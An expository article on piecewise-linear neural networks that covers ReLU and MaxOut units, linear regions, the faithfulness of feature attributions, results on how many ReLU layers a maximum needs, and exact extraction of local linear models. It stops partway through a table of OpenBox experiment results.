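# Piecewise-linear networks and the faithfulness of feature attributions

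## Piecewise-linear networks, attributions and what faithful means

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters. It takes a list of input values, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and returns one or more output values, such as a score for each kind of object the photograph might show. Many networks compute a piecewise-linear function, meaning a continuous function whose domain splits into finitely many flat-sided regions, on each of which it is linear plus a constant. Feature attribution divides one of a network's outputs among its inputs, giving each pixel, word or table column a score for its contribution. Doctors, loan officers and engineers use these scores to find out why a network gave its answer.

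Near almost every input, a piecewise-linear network is exactly a linear model. In a linear model, a feature's contribution is simply its coefficient times its value. How clearly contributions can be defined for the whole network depends on how its linear regions fit together and on what the attribution scores are supposed to mean.

### Units with flat pieces

Networks do their work in layers. DeVore, Hanin and Petrova (2020), in *Neural Network Approximation*, write a layer as

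x⁽ˡ⁾ = σ(W⁽ˡ⁾ x⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ˡ⁾)

Here x⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ is the list of values from the previous layer, W⁽ˡ⁾ is a matrix of learned weights, b⁽ˡ⁾ is a list of learned constants called biases, and σ is the activation function, which acts on each entry separately. The last layer usually omits σ. Without σ in any layer, the network would reduce to a single linear map plus a constant, however many layers it had, so the shape of the final function depends on the choice of σ.

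The commonest piecewise-linear choice is the rectified linear unit:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

It has slope 0 below zero, slope 1 above, and one kink. Leaky ReLU keeps a little slope on the negative side:

LeakyReLU(z) = max(az, z), with a small, for example 0.01

Goodfellow, Warde-Farley and colleagues (2013), in *Maxout Networks*, let the unit learn its own shape. A MaxOut unit computes k linear-plus-constant functions of its inputs and passes on the largest:

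h(x) = max(w₁·x + b₁, …, wₖ·x + bₖ)

With two pieces, one of them fixed at zero, this is a ReLU; with the pieces z and −z it is the absolute value. (Exact rewriting also works in the other direction, from MaxOut to ReLU.) Max pooling, which image networks use to shrink a picture, takes the largest value in a small patch P and has no weights of its own:

p = max of xᵢ over all i in P

Max pooling and MaxOut are closely related because both take a maximum over filter responses. In an image network, max pooling takes it over one filter's responses at neighbouring positions, while MaxOut, as Goodfellow and colleagues describe it, takes it over the responses of k different filters at the same position.

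All four units are linear between their kinks. Composing two linear-plus-constant maps gives another linear-plus-constant map, so a network of these units stays linear as long as no unit's input crosses a kink.

### A network small enough to work by hand

Take a network G with two inputs, two hidden units and one output unit:

G(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

At the input (3, 1), the first hidden unit gives ReLU(3 − 1) = 2 and the second gives ReLU(1) = 1. The output unit then gives ReLU(2 − 1) = 1.

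Each input is a point in the plane, with x1 running to the right and x2 running up. The first hidden unit switches on at the vertical line x1 = 1, and the second at the horizontal line x2 = 0. These lines divide the plane into four regions. In the upper right region both hidden units are on, and the output unit adds another boundary, the diagonal x2 = x1 − 1, which starts at the corner (1, 0). The output is positive below the diagonal and zero above it.

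An activation pattern records, for one input, which linear piece every unit is using. For ReLU units that is a list of ons and offs, and *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) defines it formally as the 0/1 masks of all the hidden layers strung together. G has three units and therefore eight conceivable patterns, of which five occur:

| Inputs | Hidden 1 | Hidden 2 | Output unit | G equals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
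| x1 < 1, x2 < 0 | off | off | off | 0 |
| x1 < 1, x2 > 0 | off | on | off | 0 |
| x1 > 1, x2 < 0 | on | off | on | x1 − 1 |
| x1 > 1, x2 > x1 − 1 | on | on | off | 0 |
| x1 > 1, 0 < x2 < x1 − 1 | on | on | on | x1 − x2 − 1 |

The input (3, 1) falls in the last row, where the formula gives 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, the same output as the forward pass.

G has three or five linear regions, depending on the definition. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) defines a linear region as a maximal connected set on which the function is linear. By that definition G has three, because the sets in the table's three zero rows touch and merge into one bent shape. If a linear region is instead a set of inputs that share an activation pattern, G has five. *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (2025) reconciles the two definitions by noting that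 each set of inputs with a common pattern lies inside one of the larger regions, which may contain several such sets. The definition by pattern is more convenient for attribution because a single forward pass reveals the pattern, and each set is convex with flat sides.

The slope differs between the two sides of a kink, so no single linear model describes the network there. The kinks in the picture of G are lines with no area, which is why statements about these networks are often limited to "almost every input".

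A network with N ReLU units has at most 2ᴺ regions, and Montúfar and colleagues show that, for suitable weights, the number grows exponentially with depth. A large image network has too many regions to list, but attribution usually requires only the region that contains the input and sometimes those between the input and a reference point.

### Which current networks are piecewise linear

Convolutional image networks with ReLU units are piecewise linear. Convolution and average pooling are linear, max pooling is piecewise linear, and batch normalization is a constant scaling and shift after training. VGG16 and ResNet50, two older image classifiers that attribution researchers still use as test beds, are both networks of this kind. The final softmax, which turns class scores into probabilities, is curved, so the exact statements apply to the logits, the scores before the softmax. Some convolutional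 networks are not piecewise linear. ConvNeXt, a newer design, uses the smooth activation GELU(z) = z·Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the GELU curve has no straight segment near zero.

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are not piecewise linear. Their feed-forward layers once came closer. According to *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026), the original transformer used ReLU, BERT and the GPT-2 and GPT-3 models used GELU, and modern models use SwiGLU. *Prox* (2026) names Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral as examples, and the open model that Meta released in October 2026, which the Muse Glimmer team (2026), in *Muse Glimmer 30B*, describe, has SwiGLU in its feed-forward layers too. SwiGLU multiplies two functions of the input together, one of them already curved:

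SwiGLU(x) = (Ux) ⊙ Swish(Vx), with Swish(z) = z·sigmoid(z)

U and V are weight matrices, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. An activation function with "ReLU" in its name is not necessarily piecewise linear either. The Nemotron-3 architecture, which *Training nGPT* (2026) adopts, uses squared ReLU, max(0, z)², which is quadratic for positive z.

Going back to plain ReLU would not make a transformer piecewise linear. Softmax attention mixes the values at different positions using weights that are ratios of exponentials of the input, and normalization layers divide by a measure of the input's spread. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, found that freezing the nonlinear factors at their values for a given text leaves a linear map that reproduces the model's output at that text with a relative error of about one in a million. This map matches the model only at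 that exact input, and its coefficients are generally not the model's slopes, whereas the linear model in a ReLU network holds throughout its region and has the true slopes as its coefficients.

### Attribution, baseline and two properties

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the usual formal definition of an attribution. For a function F, an input x and a baseline x′, an attribution is a list of scores (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of feature i to the output F(x), measured against the baseline. The baseline is an input chosen to represent the absence of the features, such as a black image for a picture classifier, and is often all zeros for other models. A baseline is needed because crediting a cause means comparing what happened with what would have happened without it.

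The choice of baseline changes the attribution. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the function x1·x2 at (1, 1) as an example. Integrated Gradients averages each feature's slope along the straight line from baseline to input, then multiplies it by the feature's change. With the baseline (0, 0), it gives each feature 1/2. With (1, 0), it gives the first feature 0 and the second 1, since only the second has changed. Both results are correct, but they explain the change in output from different baselines.

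Completeness is the property that the scores add up to the change in output:

a₁ + … + aₙ = F(x) − F(x′)

For G at (3, 1) with baseline (0, 0), where the output is 0, a complete method must assign scores that sum to 1, but completeness doesn't determine how to split that total between the features. Sundararajan and colleagues note that for min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients credits x1 with the entire output of 1. The Shapley value, which averages over the orders in which the features could be switched from baseline to input, gives 1/2 to each. They call a preference between the two methods "somewhat subjective".

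Implementation invariance is the property that two networks computing the same function always receive the same attributions. The argument for it is that attribution assigns credit for an output to the inputs, so the network's wiring should not matter. Training can also reach different weights for the same function depending on the initialization, and an explanation arguably should not depend on which weights it reached. Any attribution computed only from the function's gradients has this property. Methods that pass scores backward layer by layer using their own rules can lack it.

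Consider, though, two ways of computing the function f(x1, x2) = x1. One network uses ReLU(x1) − ReLU(−x1). Another uses

[ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(−x1 − x2)] − [ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2)]

The first bracket equals x1 + x2 and the second equals x2, so the two networks give the same output for every input, but every unit in the second network takes x2 as an input. Implementation invariance requires both networks to get the same attribution scores. Whether that is desirable depends on what the attribution is meant to be faithful to.

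### Three meanings of faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. They separate this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation, and warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge is reading a prediction of reoffending. They found no consistent formal definition of faithfulness in the literature. In practice, people mean at least three things by it.

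The scores may describe the function's *local behaviour*, meaning how the output moves when a feature changes slightly. They may predict the *response to changes*, such as deleting a feature or setting it to its baseline value. Or they may reflect the *internal computation*, meaning how the network arrived at the output. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes this last meaning precise for explanations that proceed in steps, by requiring the explanation's intermediate values to closely match the model's activations at each layer. A list of input scores has no intermediate values, so attributions need a looser definition. A follow-up, *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026), observes that explanations produced after the fact typically address the model's behaviour rather than its mechanism.

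Even in a network with one input, a function's local behaviour can differ from its response to a larger change. Sundararajan and colleagues take f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, with baseline 0. The function is flat at 2, so a score of 0 correctly describes its local behaviour. But resetting the feature to its baseline lowers the output from 1 to 0, a change correctly described by a score of 1. The slope and the score can even have opposite signs. The function ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 2) rises until x = 2 and then falls. At x = 3 its value is 1 and its slope is −1, so any complete method with baseline 0 must give the feature a score of +1, although raising the feature would lower the output.

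Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) turned this kind of example into a theorem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It covers every method that is complete and also linear, meaning that when a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get alone. These methods include Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a popular family of Shapley methods. For model classes as rich as ordinary ReLU networks, someone who sees only such scores cannot in general do better than random guessing at whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases. The gradient does show this for very small changes. The theorem concerns the worst case over all models in the class. It rules out reading the scores as slopes, but it does not make them wrong as an account of the difference from the baseline.

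Tests of how the output responds to changes in the input can disagree about the same feature. For max(x1, x2) at (1, 1), keeping x1 and setting x2 to zero preserves the whole output, so x1 alone is sufficient. Setting x1 to zero and keeping x2 also preserves the whole output, so by a removal test x1 does not matter. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that widely used criteria of this sort can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The paper argues that the scores alone do not determine what they imply about the model, and that the purpose of the explanation has to determine this.

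In real ReLU networks, an attribution can capture how the output responds to changes without reflecting the internal computation. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) optimised pixel rankings directly for insertion, a standard score that is high when a few top-ranked pixels on a blank background are enough to restore the predicted class. On VGG16 with ImageNet photographs, their rankings scored 0.729, against 0.487 for the best existing method they compared. For each photograph, they then switched off the internal channels that had carried the original prediction. The optimised rankings kept 79 per cent of their insertion score on VGG16 and 82 per cent on ResNet50, while the established methods kept between 36 and 46 per cent. The selected pixels controlled the output, but largely through parts of the network that had not carried the original prediction. The percentages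 depend on which layer is cut and on replacing the channels with zeros, so they can be used to compare methods but not to establish that any of them is faithful.

Credit law shows why anyone judging an attribution needs to know which meaning of "faithful" applies. American lenders must tell a rejected applicant the principal reasons, and under the official interpretation of the rules those reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by swapping the applicant's values for those of an approved reference profile, which measures response to changes. An applicant who wonders whether paying off a little more debt would help is asking about local behaviour. If the lender's model were the second network for f = x1 above, with x2 a protected characteristic, attributions faithful in either of the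 first two senses would give x2 a score of zero, even though every hidden unit would take it as an input.

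## Rewriting MaxOut as ReLU and ReLU as MaxOut

Like ReLU and the absolute value, leaky ReLU is a MaxOut unit with two pieces, z and az, as long as a lies between 0 and 1. Max pooling over four pixels is also a MaxOut unit, with four pieces that each equal one of the pixels. A network built from any mixture of these units is therefore a MaxOut network already, with the same layers and the same number of units. For the example network G, only the notation changes:

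G(x1, x2) = max(max(x1 − 1, 0) − max(x2, 0), 0)

Rewriting MaxOut as ReLU takes more work because a MaxOut unit compares k numbers with one another, while a ReLU only compares one number with zero. The ReLUs therefore have to take differences between the k numbers as their inputs.

### Three ways to write the larger of two numbers

Each of these formulas gives the larger of x1 and x2 exactly:

A: max(x1, x2) = x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2)

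B: max(x1, x2) = x1 + ReLU(x2 − x1)

C: max(x1, x2) = ½(x1 + x2) + ½|x1 − x2|

Rewrite A starts from x2 and adds the amount, if any, by which x1 exceeds it. Rewrite B starts from x1 and adds the amount, if any, by which x2 exceeds it. Rewrite C starts from the midpoint of the two numbers and adds half the distance between them, using |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t). At (3, 1) the three formulas give 1 + 2, 3 + 0 and 2 + 1. C is the average of A and B, and any other weighted average of A and B is also exact, so a maximum has infinitely many ReLU versions. Some attribution methods that work backward layer by layer give different scores for these versions, even though they all compute the same function.

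A MaxOut unit with two pieces outputs the larger of z1 = w1·x + b1 and z2 = w2·x + b2, where x is the layer's input. This output equals z2 + ReLU(z1 − z2), where the ReLU has weights w1 − w2 and bias b1 − b2.

Every one of these rewrites leaves a linear term outside the ReLUs, and in a plain layered network that term still has to reach the next layer. A single ReLU would replace it with zero whenever it was negative. Two ReLUs carry it intact:

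x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

For x = 3 the right side is 3 − 0, and for x = −3 it is 0 − 3. Rewrite A then uses three ReLUs:

max(x1, x2) = ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2)

B also uses three, and C uses four. The next layer's weights handle the signs and the addition, so the rewrite adds no layer. As Rueß and colleagues (2026) note in *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra*, any MaxOut network with two pieces per unit therefore converts to a ReLU network with the same number of hidden layers, each at most three times as wide.

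The conversion often needs fewer ReLUs than that. One ReLU is enough to pass on a number that is never negative, such as a pixel's brightness or the output of an earlier ReLU. In a network with skip connections, which add a layer's input directly to a later layer, the linear term needs no ReLU. A leaky ReLU takes two, because it equals ReLU(z) − a·ReLU(−z).

### Pairing for more than two pieces

For a unit with k pieces, the obvious method is a knockout tournament. One layer of ReLUs takes the maximum of each pair, the next layer pairs up the winners, and so on:

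max(x1, x2, x3, x4) = max(max(x1, x2), max(x3, x4))

Computing the maximum of k numbers by comparing them in pairs takes log2(k) hidden layers, rounded up, because each round halves how many numbers remain. There are k − 1 comparisons in total, and each uses three ReLUs. The construction therefore needs 3(k − 1) ReLUs when k is a power of two, and slightly more otherwise, because a number without a partner needs two ReLUs to carry it to the next round.

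Max pooling over a 2 × 2 patch thus becomes two hidden layers with nine ReLUs in all. If the pooling follows a ReLU layer, as it usually does, its inputs are never negative and six ReLUs are enough. Pooling over a 3 × 3 patch compares nine numbers and takes four hidden layers.

### Every piecewise-linear function is a sum of maxima

Every piecewise-linear function, not just a MaxOut unit, is a combination of maxima. A convex piecewise-linear function, which bends only upward, is the maximum of its linear pieces. Any other piecewise-linear function is the difference of two convex ones. Goodfellow and colleagues used this fact to show that subtracting one MaxOut unit from another can produce any piecewise-linear function, if both have enough pieces.

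The reason is easiest to see in two dimensions. Wherever the function bends downward along a line, we can add a multiple of a ReLU that bends upward along the same line. Once this has removed every downward bend, the result is convex. The added ReLUs are also convex, and subtracting them from the result recovers the original function.

G bends downward in only one place, along the line x2 = 0 to the right of x1 = 1. Adding ReLU(x2) flattens that bend and leaves a maximum of three linear pieces, so

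G(x1, x2) = max(0, x1 − 1, x2) − max(0, x2)

At (3, 1) this gives 2 − 1 = 1, as before.

The convex functions in such a difference may have many pieces, but Shuning Wang and Xusheng Sun proved in 2005 that every piecewise-linear function of d inputs can be written by adding and subtracting finitely many maxima, each of at most d + 1 linear-plus-constant functions. G has two inputs, and its maxima have three and two entries, within the limit of three.

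Therefore, if a ReLU network with k hidden layers can compute the maximum of d + 1 numbers, k hidden layers are enough to compute any piecewise-linear function of d inputs. Copies of the network run side by side, and the output layer adds and subtracts their results. With the pairing construction, k is log2(d + 1), rounded up.

### How many layers a maximum needs

One hidden layer of ReLUs can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs as closely as one likes, but it cannot exactly compute the maximum of three numbers. With two inputs, each ReLU in a single hidden layer bends along a whole straight line, and the change in slope across the line is constant along its length. If several ReLUs share a line, their changes in slope add up to another constant, so the network bends along the entire line or nowhere on it. The function max(0, x1, x2) bends along three half-lines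 that stop at the origin, so a single hidden layer cannot compute it. G's bends also stop at a corner, (1, 0), so G needs both of its ReLU layers.

Anirbit Mukherjee and Amitabh Basu published this lower bound in 2017. Safran (2026), in *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks*, found that their proof did not cover ReLUs that share a line, and gave a complete proof.

In 2021 Christoph Hertrich, Amitabh Basu, Marco Di Summa and Martin Skutella conjectured that pairing is the best possible method, so that the maximum of n numbers needs log2(n) hidden layers however wide they are. Other researchers then proved the conjecture for special cases, including networks whose weights are all whole numbers. For general weights it is false. Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025), in *Better Neural Network Expressivity*, computed the maximum of five numbers with two hidden layers, where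 pairing takes three. Their formula has nine terms:

2·max(x1, …, x5) = P1 + P2 + P3 + P4 + Q − R13 − R14 − R23 − R24

Three of the terms show the pattern:

P1 = max(max(2x5, x1 + x2), max(x1, x3) + max(x1, x4))

Q = max(2x5, max(x1 + x2, x3 + x4))

R13 = max(max(2x5, x1 + x3), max(x1 + x2, x3 + x4))

The other P terms come from P1 by exchanging x1 with x2, or the pair (x1, x2) with the pair (x3, x4). The other R terms replace x1 + x3 with the pair in their subscript. In every term, the first hidden layer computes the inner maxima and the second computes the outermost one.

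We can check the formula case by case. If x5 is the largest number, each of the nine terms equals 2x5, so adding five of them and subtracting four leaves 2x5. If x1 is the largest, P1 equals 2x1, and the other eight terms cancel in pairs because P2 = R23, P3 = R13, P4 = R14, and Q = R24. The remaining cases follow by symmetry.

Rueß and colleagues raised the limit to twelve numbers in July 2026, using a computer search. They considered terms of the form max(S, T), where S and T are sums of pairwise maxima, and summed each one over all orderings of the inputs. These sums don't depend on the order of the inputs, so a formula that is correct for inputs in increasing order is correct for all inputs. With the inputs in order, each pairwise maximum is the later of its two inputs, and the right weights can be found by solving linear equations in exact fractions. The solution for five numbers used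 3 of 131 candidates, and the solution for twelve used 16,536 of 12,337,637. The equations for thirteen were too large for the available computers.

Both advances also helped with deeper networks, because their small constructions can replace parts of a larger tournament. The table gives the largest number of inputs whose maximum each method can compute.

| Hidden layers | Pairing | 2025 construction | July 2026 construction |
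|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
| 3 | 8 | 11 | 72 |
| 4 | 16 | 29 | 432 |

In August 2026, Wang and Basu reported different, independently found formulas that compute the maximum of five to eight numbers with two hidden layers (*Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks*). They described it as completely open whether any fixed number of layers is enough for all maxima. Two months later, Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues proved in *Two ReLU Layers Is All You Need* that two hidden layers are enough for the maximum of any number of inputs, and hence for every piecewise-linear function.

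### The proof in outline

Brunck and colleagues give two proofs. One uses homological algebra, and the other treats maxima as solid shapes that one can cut up and reassemble.

We can represent a maximum of linear functions as a shape by plotting each function's coefficients as a point. For max(x1, x2, x3), the points are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the corners of a triangle. The maximum at x is the largest value of p·x over all points p in the triangle. For the maximum of n numbers, the shape is a simplex with n corners, which generalises the triangle and the tetrahedron.

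Adding two functions then corresponds to adding every point of one function's shape to every point of the other's, which turns two non-parallel segments into a parallelogram. Taking the larger of two functions at each input corresponds to taking the smallest convex shape that contains both of their shapes.

The shape of max(a·x, b·x) is the segment from a to b, so one hidden layer can build sums of segments, which are parallelograms or, in higher dimensions, parallelepipeds. Another hidden layer can join a parallelepiped to a single point to make a pyramid, which Brunck and colleagues call a paramid. The output layer can add and subtract any number of paramids, so the task is to make the simplex from them.

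Cutting a shape into pieces requires no extra layers. The functions of the pieces add up to the function of the whole, apart from corrections for the walls where pieces meet. The walls have fewer dimensions than the pieces, and their functions reduce to maxima of fewer numbers. In a proof by induction on the number of arguments of the maximum, one can ignore these corrections because earlier steps already cover smaller maxima. Cutting also explains the d + 1 in Wang and Sun's theorem, because one can cut any solid in d dimensions into simplices, each with d + 1 corners.

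Brunck and colleagues enlarge the simplex n times and move its centre to the origin, so the coordinates of every point add up to 0 and none is below −1. They cut it wherever a coordinate is zero. For n = 3, this divides a large triangle into three parallelograms and three small triangles, which are shifted copies of the original. A parallelogram is a sum of two segments, so its function reduces to maxima of two numbers. For every n, the n pieces with exactly one negative coordinate are shifted copies of the original simplex, and every other piece is a sum of lower-dimensional simplices, which they can ignore in the proof.

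The last step is to match these pieces with paramids. If the lowest coordinate of a point in the enlarged simplex is −t, the other coordinates add up to t, so in any chosen order they are the steps of a walk from 0 to t. Each paramid contains the points whose walks stay within certain limits, and it counts as plus one or minus one. For each point, these counts cancel except for walks that step up whenever they are below t and down whenever they are above it. Once the order of the upward steps and the order of the downward steps are fixed, there is exactly one such walk. A point with s positive coordinates therefore has a total count of s!(n − 1 − s)!, apart from its sign, where s! = 1·2·…·s is the number of ways to order s things.

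This total is the same throughout each piece, so the signed sum of the paramids equals a weighted sum of the pieces. After removing the lower-dimensional terms, only the n copies of the original simplex remain, each with weight (n − 1)! up to a common sign, which makes n! simplices in total. Dividing by n! completes the step from n − 1 numbers to n.

Brunck and colleagues used the AI tool Claude Code to write this proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Other researchers published proofs of the same theorem at about the same time.

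### The cost of two layers

The theorem does not limit the width of the two layers. Its proof builds each maximum from smaller ones. In *Two Hidden Layers Suffice*, Zimmermann (2026) puts the second-layer width of this construction at roughly 2 to a power proportional to N² for N numbers. Zimmermann's alternative, the Caterpillar Net, avoids building maxima from smaller ones and lowers the exponent to the order of N·log N.

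The name comes from caterpillar trees, which consist of a path with single leaves attached along it. Zimmermann leaves out one input, arranges the rest on such a tree, and forms terms like this:

max(x_out, x_end + the sum of ReLU(x_parent − x_child) over the edges of the tree)

Here x_out is the input left out and x_end is the input at the end of the path. With three numbers, the tree has a single edge and the term becomes max(x0, x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2)), which is rewrite A followed by a comparison with x0. With more numbers, a single term no longer equals the maximum, but the errors cancel in a weighted sum of terms from many trees and simplified versions of those terms.

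The following table gives the widths from Zimmermann's formulas for small N. For comparison, it also gives the widths for pairing, which uses three ReLUs per match and two for each number without a partner.

| Numbers compared | Pairing, width of each layer | Caterpillar Net, width of each layer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5, 3 | 7, 5 |
| 4 | 6, 3 | 11, 314 |
| 5 | 8, 5, 3 | 16, 9,702 |
| 6 | 9, 5, 3 | 22, 315,872 |
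| 8 | 12, 6, 3 | 37, 496,868,850 |

For eight numbers, using one fewer layer raises the total from 21 ReLUs to almost 500 million. These widths are far above the minimum, at least for small N. The nine-term formula for five numbers needs only eleven ReLUs in its second layer, one for each term and two to carry the combined linear part. *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum* (Myrisiotis, 2026) gives a network for six numbers with hidden layers of 17 and 41 ReLUs.

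Nobody knows how much narrower the second layer could be in general. Safran proved that with two hidden layers, the wider one needs at least about n²/8 ReLUs for n numbers. For a hundred numbers that is roughly 1,200, while the widest layer in the pairing construction has 150. Zimmermann showed that the Caterpillar Net's first layer is close to the smallest possible, but gave no lower bound for the second layer that grows with N.

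The weights are another obstacle. Brunck and colleagues' construction divides by n!, which is 3,628,800 for ten numbers. They show that the number of binary digits each weight needs grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Some such division is unavoidable, because earlier work implies that any two-layer network that computes the maximum must divide by every prime up to about √n.

Ordinary computers cannot store such weights exactly, because they use floating-point numbers, which are whole numbers multiplied or divided by powers of two. They must round even 1/3. Gennadiy Averkov, Christopher Hojny and Maximilian Merkert proved in 2025 that a network whose weights are all finite decimals needs at least log₃(n) hidden layers, rounded up, to compute the maximum of n numbers. Every floating-point number is a finite decimal, so a network with two hidden layers and floating-point weights cannot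 compute the maximum of ten or more numbers exactly, even if its arithmetic is free of rounding errors. Computers can store the weights for pairing exactly, since rewrites A and B use only 1 and −1, and C adds only ½.

Converting MaxOut to ReLU is practical when each unit is converted separately and has few pieces. A MaxOut layer with two pieces per unit becomes one ReLU layer at most three times as wide. A layer with four pieces per unit becomes two ReLU layers, with about nine ReLUs for each original unit.

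Rewriting an entire deep network as one with two hidden layers is possible in theory but not in practice. For a function with d inputs and p different linear pieces, the best general bound on the number of maxima in Wang and Sun's sum grows like p to the power d + 1, according to Bakaev and colleagues. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, and each maximum in the sum could have 150,529 entries. Zimmermann's recipe defines every weight of the Caterpillar Net, but calculating those weights is infeasible even for a single maximum of many numbers.

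## Extracting the exact linear model at an input

We can find the local linear model of a ReLU network at an input by running the input through the network, recording which units are on, and fixing every unit in its on or off state. The network then reduces to a chain of matrix multiplications and bias additions, which combine into a single matrix and a constant.

Write z⁽ˡ⁾ = W⁽ˡ⁾x⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ˡ⁾ for the values that enter the units of layer l. The steps are:

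1. Run the input forward and record whether the value entering each unit is positive.
2. For each hidden layer, form a diagonal matrix D⁽ˡ⁾ with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. The layer's output is then D⁽ˡ⁾z⁽ˡ⁾.
3. Multiply all the matrices together to get the weights.
4. Pass each layer's biases through the later matrices and add up the results to get the constant.

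For two hidden layers and a linear output layer, Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*, write the weights A and the constant c as

A = W⁽³⁾ D⁽²⁾ W⁽²⁾ D⁽¹⁾ W⁽¹⁾

c = b⁽³⁾ + W⁽³⁾ D⁽²⁾ b⁽²⁾ + W⁽³⁾ D⁽²⁾ W⁽²⁾ D⁽¹⁾ b⁽¹⁾

The network equals Ax + c throughout the linear region, and each row of A holds the weights for one output. On its current piece, any other piecewise-linear unit with a single input z computes rz + t, so its slope r goes into D⁽ˡ⁾ and its intercept t is included in the constants. For example, a leaky ReLU with a negative input has r = a and t = 0.

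In the example network G, the first layer has the identity matrix as its weights and (−1, 0) as its biases, and the output unit has weights (1, −1) and no bias. At (3, 1) the values entering the three units are 2, 1 and 1, so every unit is on and every slope is 1. The weights are therefore (1, −1), and the constant is 1·(−1) + (−1)·0 = −1:

G(x1, x2) = x1 − x2 − 1

The signs from step 1 also give the region where G equals this model, which is where x1 − 1 > 0, x2 > 0 and x1 − x2 − 1 > 0. In a deeper network, the value entering each unit is a linear function of the input as long as the earlier units keep their states, so each ReLU adds one linear inequality.

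Ordinary machine-learning software can compute the gradient of each output at the input, which is that output's row of A. The constant is f(x) − Ax, which for G is 1 − (3 − 1) = −1. This method can fail when the input is exactly on a kink, because software usually sets the ReLU's slope to 0 there. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) at x = 0, it then returns a slope of 0, although the function equals x and has slope 1.

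The inequalities require the gradient of every hidden unit, which is slow to compute one unit at a time. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, freeze the activation pattern and feed the frozen network an all-zero input, then one input per feature with a 1 for that feature and zeros elsewhere. Each unit's output on the all-zero input is its constant term, and subtracting that constant from its outputs on the other inputs gives its gradient. On a network with 1,200 hidden units, a training step that needed all these gradients took 27 milliseconds this way and 312 by ordinary backpropagation.

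### When the units are MaxOut

For a MaxOut unit, record which of the k pieces was largest and put that piece's weights and bias in place of the unit. If Ŵ⁽ˡ⁾ and b̂⁽ˡ⁾ collect the winning weights and biases of layer l, then

A = W⁽³⁾ Ŵ⁽²⁾ Ŵ⁽¹⁾

c = b⁽³⁾ + W⁽³⁾ b̂⁽²⁾ + W⁽³⁾ Ŵ⁽²⁾ b̂⁽¹⁾

The model holds as long as every winner keeps winning. If piece i wins in a first-layer unit, this means

(wᵢ − wⱼ)·x + (bᵢ − bⱼ) ≥ 0 for every other piece j

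Each unit therefore adds k − 1 inequalities. Lee and colleagues derive these inequalities for a single unit. The same comparison applies in deeper layers once the earlier layers' linear model replaces x.

The MaxOut form of G from the previous section, max(0, x1 − 1, x2) − max(0, x2), has one three-piece unit and one two-piece unit. At (3, 1) the three pieces equal 0, 2 and 1, so x1 − 1 is largest, and in the other unit x2 is largest. The model is again x1 − 1 − x2, with the same three inequalities. Elsewhere the two forms divide the plane differently. Above the diagonal, where G is zero and x2 is positive, the ReLU network has two activation patterns, separated by the line x1 = 1. In the MaxOut form x2 is the largest piece in both units on either side of that line, so there is only one pattern. The region extracted with the slopes therefore depends on how the network is written, even though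 the slopes themselves depend only on the function.

### OpenBox

*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) turns this extraction into a method called OpenBox. The paper requires an interpretation to be exact, meaning mathematically equivalent to the network, and consistent, meaning similar for similar inputs. For each new activation pattern it finds among the training inputs, OpenBox stores the linear model and the inequalities that bound its region. The explanation for a class is its row of A.

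The OpenBox theorem states that each region is convex and bounded by at most two linear inequalities per hidden unit. Two are enough because the input to each unit must stay between two neighbouring kinks in its activation function. One is enough for a ReLU, which has a single kink. Many of these inequalities are redundant, and OpenBox removes the redundant ones.

The algebra ensures that the extracted linear model is exact, but consistency is guaranteed only within a region, where all inputs share one model. Similar inputs on opposite sides of a boundary can have quite different models. For example, the linear model for G is x1 − x2 − 1 at (3, 1.9) and 0 at (3, 2.1).

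Chu and colleagues list MaxOut among the networks OpenBox covers, but their proof assumes that each unit applies a function to a single number, whereas a MaxOut unit takes the largest of several. Their experiments use only ReLU. The claim is still true, because the proof extends easily to MaxOut when its intervals are replaced with inequalities that specify which of a unit's values is largest.

The experiments used 20,000 synthetic points in the plane and two pairs of classes from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 greyscale pictures of clothing. Each pair had 8,000 training images. Chu and colleagues also trained a version of each network with sparse, non-negative weights to make the explanations easier to read.

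| Data | Inputs | Hidden units | Patterns found | Patterns found, sparse version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
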